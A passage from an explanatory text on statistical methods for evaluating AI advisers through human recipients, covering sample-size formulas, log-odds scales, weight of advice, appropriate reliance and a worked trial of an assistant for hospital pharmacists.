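A time limit gives skilled people room to improve, but it may test only whether the help reduces how much they have to read. Another way to avoid a ceiling effect is to measure time instead of accuracy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that researchers reproduced the results of published papers faster with an AI agent's help. The study had only 20 papers and five participants, all of them co-authors, so it couldn't show whether the agent helped more in some fields than in others.

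Any comparison with unaided people also needs a control group that really is unaided. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. Either would make the tested assistant look less helpful than it is.

### How many answers a comparison needs

The ideal listeners of the crossword model show how much harder it is to compare advisers through skilled recipients. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed in each group is approximately

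n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% two-sided test and 0.84 to the 80% power.

| What researchers compare | Good adviser | Poor adviser | Answers needed per adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice itself | 80% | 40% | 20 |
| Results of recipients who know 30% | 86% | 58% | 37 |
| Results of recipients who know 90% | 98% | 94% | 373 |

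The difference between the advisers is one-seventh as large with the stronger recipients, and the sample-size formula squares that difference. Answers near the ceiling vary less, which partly offsets this, but a test with the stronger recipients still needs about ten times as many answers. Scoring the advice directly requires the smallest sample because no recipient reduces the difference.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims. That raises the two recipients' numbers to 633 and 62.

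A crossed design also has to compare the two differences with each other, which statisticians call testing the interaction. With ideal listeners, the differences are 4 and 28 points, and about 60 answers in each of the four groups would be enough. At the rates Berger and colleagues found for real recipients, the differences would be 8.6 and 11.9 points, and detecting the gap between them would take about 5,100 answers per group. Yet telling the two advisers apart would take about 270 answers per adviser with either recipient, so at these rates the recipient's skill would hardly hide the difference in the quality of advice.

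All these numbers assume independent answers. If one person answers 20 questions, their skill and habits affect all 20, so the answers tell researchers less than 20 answers from different people would. When each person has only one adviser, the usual correction is to multiply the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The 373 answers become about 1,080, from 55 people per adviser, and the 37 become about 107, from six people. Giving everyone both advisers largely removes the effect of general skill, which raises or lowers a person's scores with both. It doesn't remove differences in how people respond to good and bad advice.

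A similar problem arises when many people answer the same questions. People with AI advice had done better than both unaided people and the AI. When *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reanalyzed the results, treating the questions as samples from a larger pool, that advantage held for judging book and beer reviews but not for law-school admission questions. Adding more people would not have fixed this, because the uncertainty came from having so few questions.

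### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether skill appears to hide advice quality can also depend on the scale. Many statistical models, including those of item response theory, use log-odds:

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| Recipient's unaided accuracy | Results with good and poor adviser | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
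| 90% | 98% and 94% | 4 | 1.14 |
| 30% | 86% and 58% | 28 | 1.49 |

The weaker recipient's difference is seven times as large as the stronger one's in percentage points, but only about a third larger in log-odds. If the stronger recipient had scored 98.6% with the good adviser instead of 98%, the two differences would be equal in log-odds and there would be no interaction on that scale, although they would still be 4.6 and 28 percentage points.

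Both scales are valid, but they answer different questions. Percentage points are better for testing whether success rates hide a bad adviser, because those are the results people see. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether skilled people respond to advice differently after accounting for the ceiling. Researchers should choose the main scale before they see the data, because if they try both, they could easily find an interaction on one of them.

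Switching to log-odds also doesn't recover the information lost near a ceiling. Telling the advisers apart would then take about 415 answers per adviser with the stronger recipient and 44 with the weaker one, slightly more than with percentage points.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, researchers often measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

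Suppose a man estimates that a repair will cost $300, an adviser says $400, and he changes his estimate to $350. His weight of advice is 0.5, where 0 means he ignored the adviser and 1 means he adopted the adviser's figure. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that a final answer close to the advice can mean different things. If the man had first estimated $390 and kept that estimate, his final answer would have been closer to the adviser's even though he ignored the advice.

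An average weight on advice can also mislead. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), people changed their first answer in roughly 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the task and the adviser.

The method of averaging can reverse a ranking. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) compared a company's AI, a personal AI and a human expert as advisers on forecasts. An analysis that pooled all the forecasts gave the company's AI the highest weight, 0.65, and the other two 0.55. When the researchers averaged within each person first, the company's AI had the lowest weight, 0.38, against 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. Pooling gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the person's first answer.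 The within-person method left out cases where the advice and first answer were very close, because dividing by a tiny difference can produce absurd weights. The uncertainty ranges in the pooled analysis overlapped widely, so neither ranking is secure.

Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice deserved the weight it got. Someone who always moves halfway toward the advice scores 0.5 however good the adviser is.

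### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured it and found two common methods, each used in ten of them. The older method uses only the advice and the final answer. The newer one, from Schemmer and colleagues, also uses the first answer and measures f and 1 − h.

The older method's results also depend on the recipient's skill. The next table applies both methods to two people who treat advice identically, at the rates Berger and colleagues found.

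| Measure | Knows 90% of answers | Knows 30% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older method: right final answer after right advice | 93% | 54% |
| Older method: right final answer after wrong advice | 72% | 24% |
| Newer method: adopts right advice after a wrong first answer | 34% | 34% |
| Newer method: keeps a right first answer after wrong advice | 80% | 80% |

By the older method, the first person seems far better at using advice, but she is only better at the task.

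The newer method needs more data because it leaves out most of the answers. If someone who is right 90% of the time on her own answers 100 questions with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, she will give a wrong first answer and get right advice on only about eight. On about 18, she will give a right first answer and get wrong advice. Measurements from skilled people are also scarce because 20 of the 22 studies recruited laypeople.

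### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

A person can lose value by following an AI too often, or by following it about the right number of times but on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 X-rays. Each X-ray either shows a fracture or doesn't, so on each one either the doctor or the AI is right. Half the images are blurred and half are clear. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 blurred images but only 15 of the 50 clear ones. The doctor follows the AI on 45 blurred images and 25 clear ones. Among images of the same kind, she can't tell when the AI is right.

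| Decision rule | Expected right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the AI (baseline) | 60 |
| Follow the AI on blurred images only (benchmark) | 80 |
| Follow the AI 70 times, on the best 70 images | 72 |
| What the doctor does | 66 |

The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. The benchmark is the best anyone could do by choosing between the two answers with the information available. The 20-point difference between them is the most combining the doctor and the AI could add.

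The doctor falls 14 short of the benchmark. Eight of those come from following the AI 70 times instead of 50, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other six come from following it on the wrong images, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the possible gain of 20, which gives 40% and 30%. The doctor achieves the remaining 30% of the gain.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the law-school admission questions in this way and found that nearly all the loss in performance came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suggested that people relied on the AI too much when it explained its answers. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss, so telling them to trust the AI less would have helped little.

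In another dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the people's answers. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. Dividing by such a small possible gain also makes ordinary mistakes look very large, as normalised gain does when there is little room to improve.

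The method requires people to give their own answers before they see the advice, and its benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. If a computer treats each X-ray as its own category, it can pick whichever answer turned out to be right. This exaggerates what anyone could have known, and therefore the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this version of the benchmark for their main results, but found the same pattern when they grouped similar cases.

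The framework mainly evaluates how people use advice. It can also help compare advisers, because the benchmark measures how much each adviser's answers could have added to these people's own. If two advisers have very different benchmarks but people get similar results with both, the way people use the advice is hiding the difference between the advisers.

### Whether results from weak recipients apply to strong ones

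Measuring the quality of advice often takes fewer answers from weak recipients than from capable ones, but the two groups may not get the same advice. An expert may ask a chatbot a better question than a beginner would and so get a different reply. Even identical advice may help a beginner but not an expert.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* has evidence on the first point. Models rated how much people's messages took account of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. People who did this more got better replies, but those who were better at answering alone did not. So in that experiment, a weak recipient's conversations would have been a fair sample of the advice a strong recipient got. However, the study measured unaided ability only roughly, which could hide a modest relationship between that ability and the quality of the replies.

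Strong recipients may also follow the same kind of advice much less often. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), an AI suggested moves to people playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Newcomers accepted 32.6% of the suggestions and experienced players accepted 6.4%. The advice brought newcomers up to the experienced players' level, but a test with newcomers would greatly overstate the benefit that better suggestions could bring to players who seldom follow them.

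The gap between adviser and recipient doesn't reliably predict how much the recipient benefits either. Carro and colleagues describe the gap between debaters and judges as largest for people and for small open-weight models. Debate helped the people, but it made one of the small models, Gemma-3-4B, much less accurate.

Results transfer more easily between recipients when the help contains information that none of them has. In *RefineBench* (2025), models revised their answers to tasks graded with checklists. A second attempt barely changed the scores without the checklist, but with it Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 45.0% and the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 29.5% to 70.7%, about 40 points each. The checklist contained the grading criteria, which neither model could have known in full. But ordinary advice, such as an explanation of a method, overlaps much more with what a strong model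 already knows.

The most serious problem is that weak recipients can rank two advisers in the wrong order. For example, a recipient might compare two guides to a tax form, one that explains the basics and one that lists rare exceptions.

| Reader | No guide | Guide to the basics | Guide to exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30% | 60% | 35% |
| Accountant | 90% | 90% | 97% |

Tests with beginners would favour the first guide by 25 points, and testing more beginners would not correct the mistake. An accounting firm should test accountants, using forms they often get wrong so that there is room for improvement. Results with beginners are still good evidence that a guide contains useful information.

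The same caution applies to oversight, because the people who supervise future AI systems may be experts working on problems too hard for them, and a layperson struggling with an exam question is an imperfect substitute for them. If the same help ranks best with several kinds of judge, each working on problems they find hard, the ranking is more likely to hold for other judges.

### A trial of an assistant for pharmacists

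Suppose a hospital wants to know whether to replace an assistant that helps its pharmacists check prescriptions. For each prescription, a pharmacist must choose one of four actions: approve it, change the dose, change the drug or order a test. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Specialists agree on the right action for several hundred past prescriptions. Ten pharmacists who will not take part in the trial judge them unaided, and the hospital keeps 120 that they get right about half the time.
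2. Both assistants write a recommendation for each of the 120, and specialists score them without knowing which assistant wrote which. If the old assistant is right 60% of the time and the new one 80%, about 79 recommendations from each would be enough to detect the difference.
3. Eighty pharmacists each judge 60 of the prescriptions, 20 with the old assistant, 20 with the new one and 20 with a placebo. The placebo gives accurate general facts about the drugs in the same format, but nothing that helps with the decision. The hospital randomises which prescriptions go with which kind of help, as well as their order.
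4. On a random half of the prescriptions, pharmacists record their own choice before they see the help.
5. Another 20 pharmacists question both assistants freely about ten prescriptions each, and specialists score what the assistants tell them. This shows whether the prepared recommendations resemble the advice that pharmacists get in conversation.

If the pharmacists know half the answers and treat advice as the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets did, they would get 56.2% right with the old assistant and 61.6% with the new one. Detecting that difference would take about 1,300 independent answers per assistant. The trial collects 1,600, which leaves some margin for repeated answers from the same pharmacists. The hospital should run a small pilot to check that this margin is large enough.

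The placebo shows whether either assistant's advice does more than prompt a second look. If the new assistant's recommendations are better but the pharmacists' results are not, their first answers can help to explain why:

| What the trial finds | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Most first answers were right | Little headroom | Harder prescriptions |
| Wrong first answers stayed the same after right advice | Pharmacists ignored good advice | Clearer reasons, or feedback on the assistant's record |
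| Pharmacists corrected more errors with the new assistant but also abandoned more right answers | Too much deference to the new assistant | Practice in spotting its mistakes |

The hospital tests pharmacists rather than trainees because pharmacists will use the assistant. This requires harder prescriptions than usual, so the gain in the trial will be larger than the gain at work. If one prescription in 20 is this hard and the assistants make no difference to the rest, an improvement of 5.4 percentage points in the trial means about 27 more right decisions in every 10,000 prescriptions.
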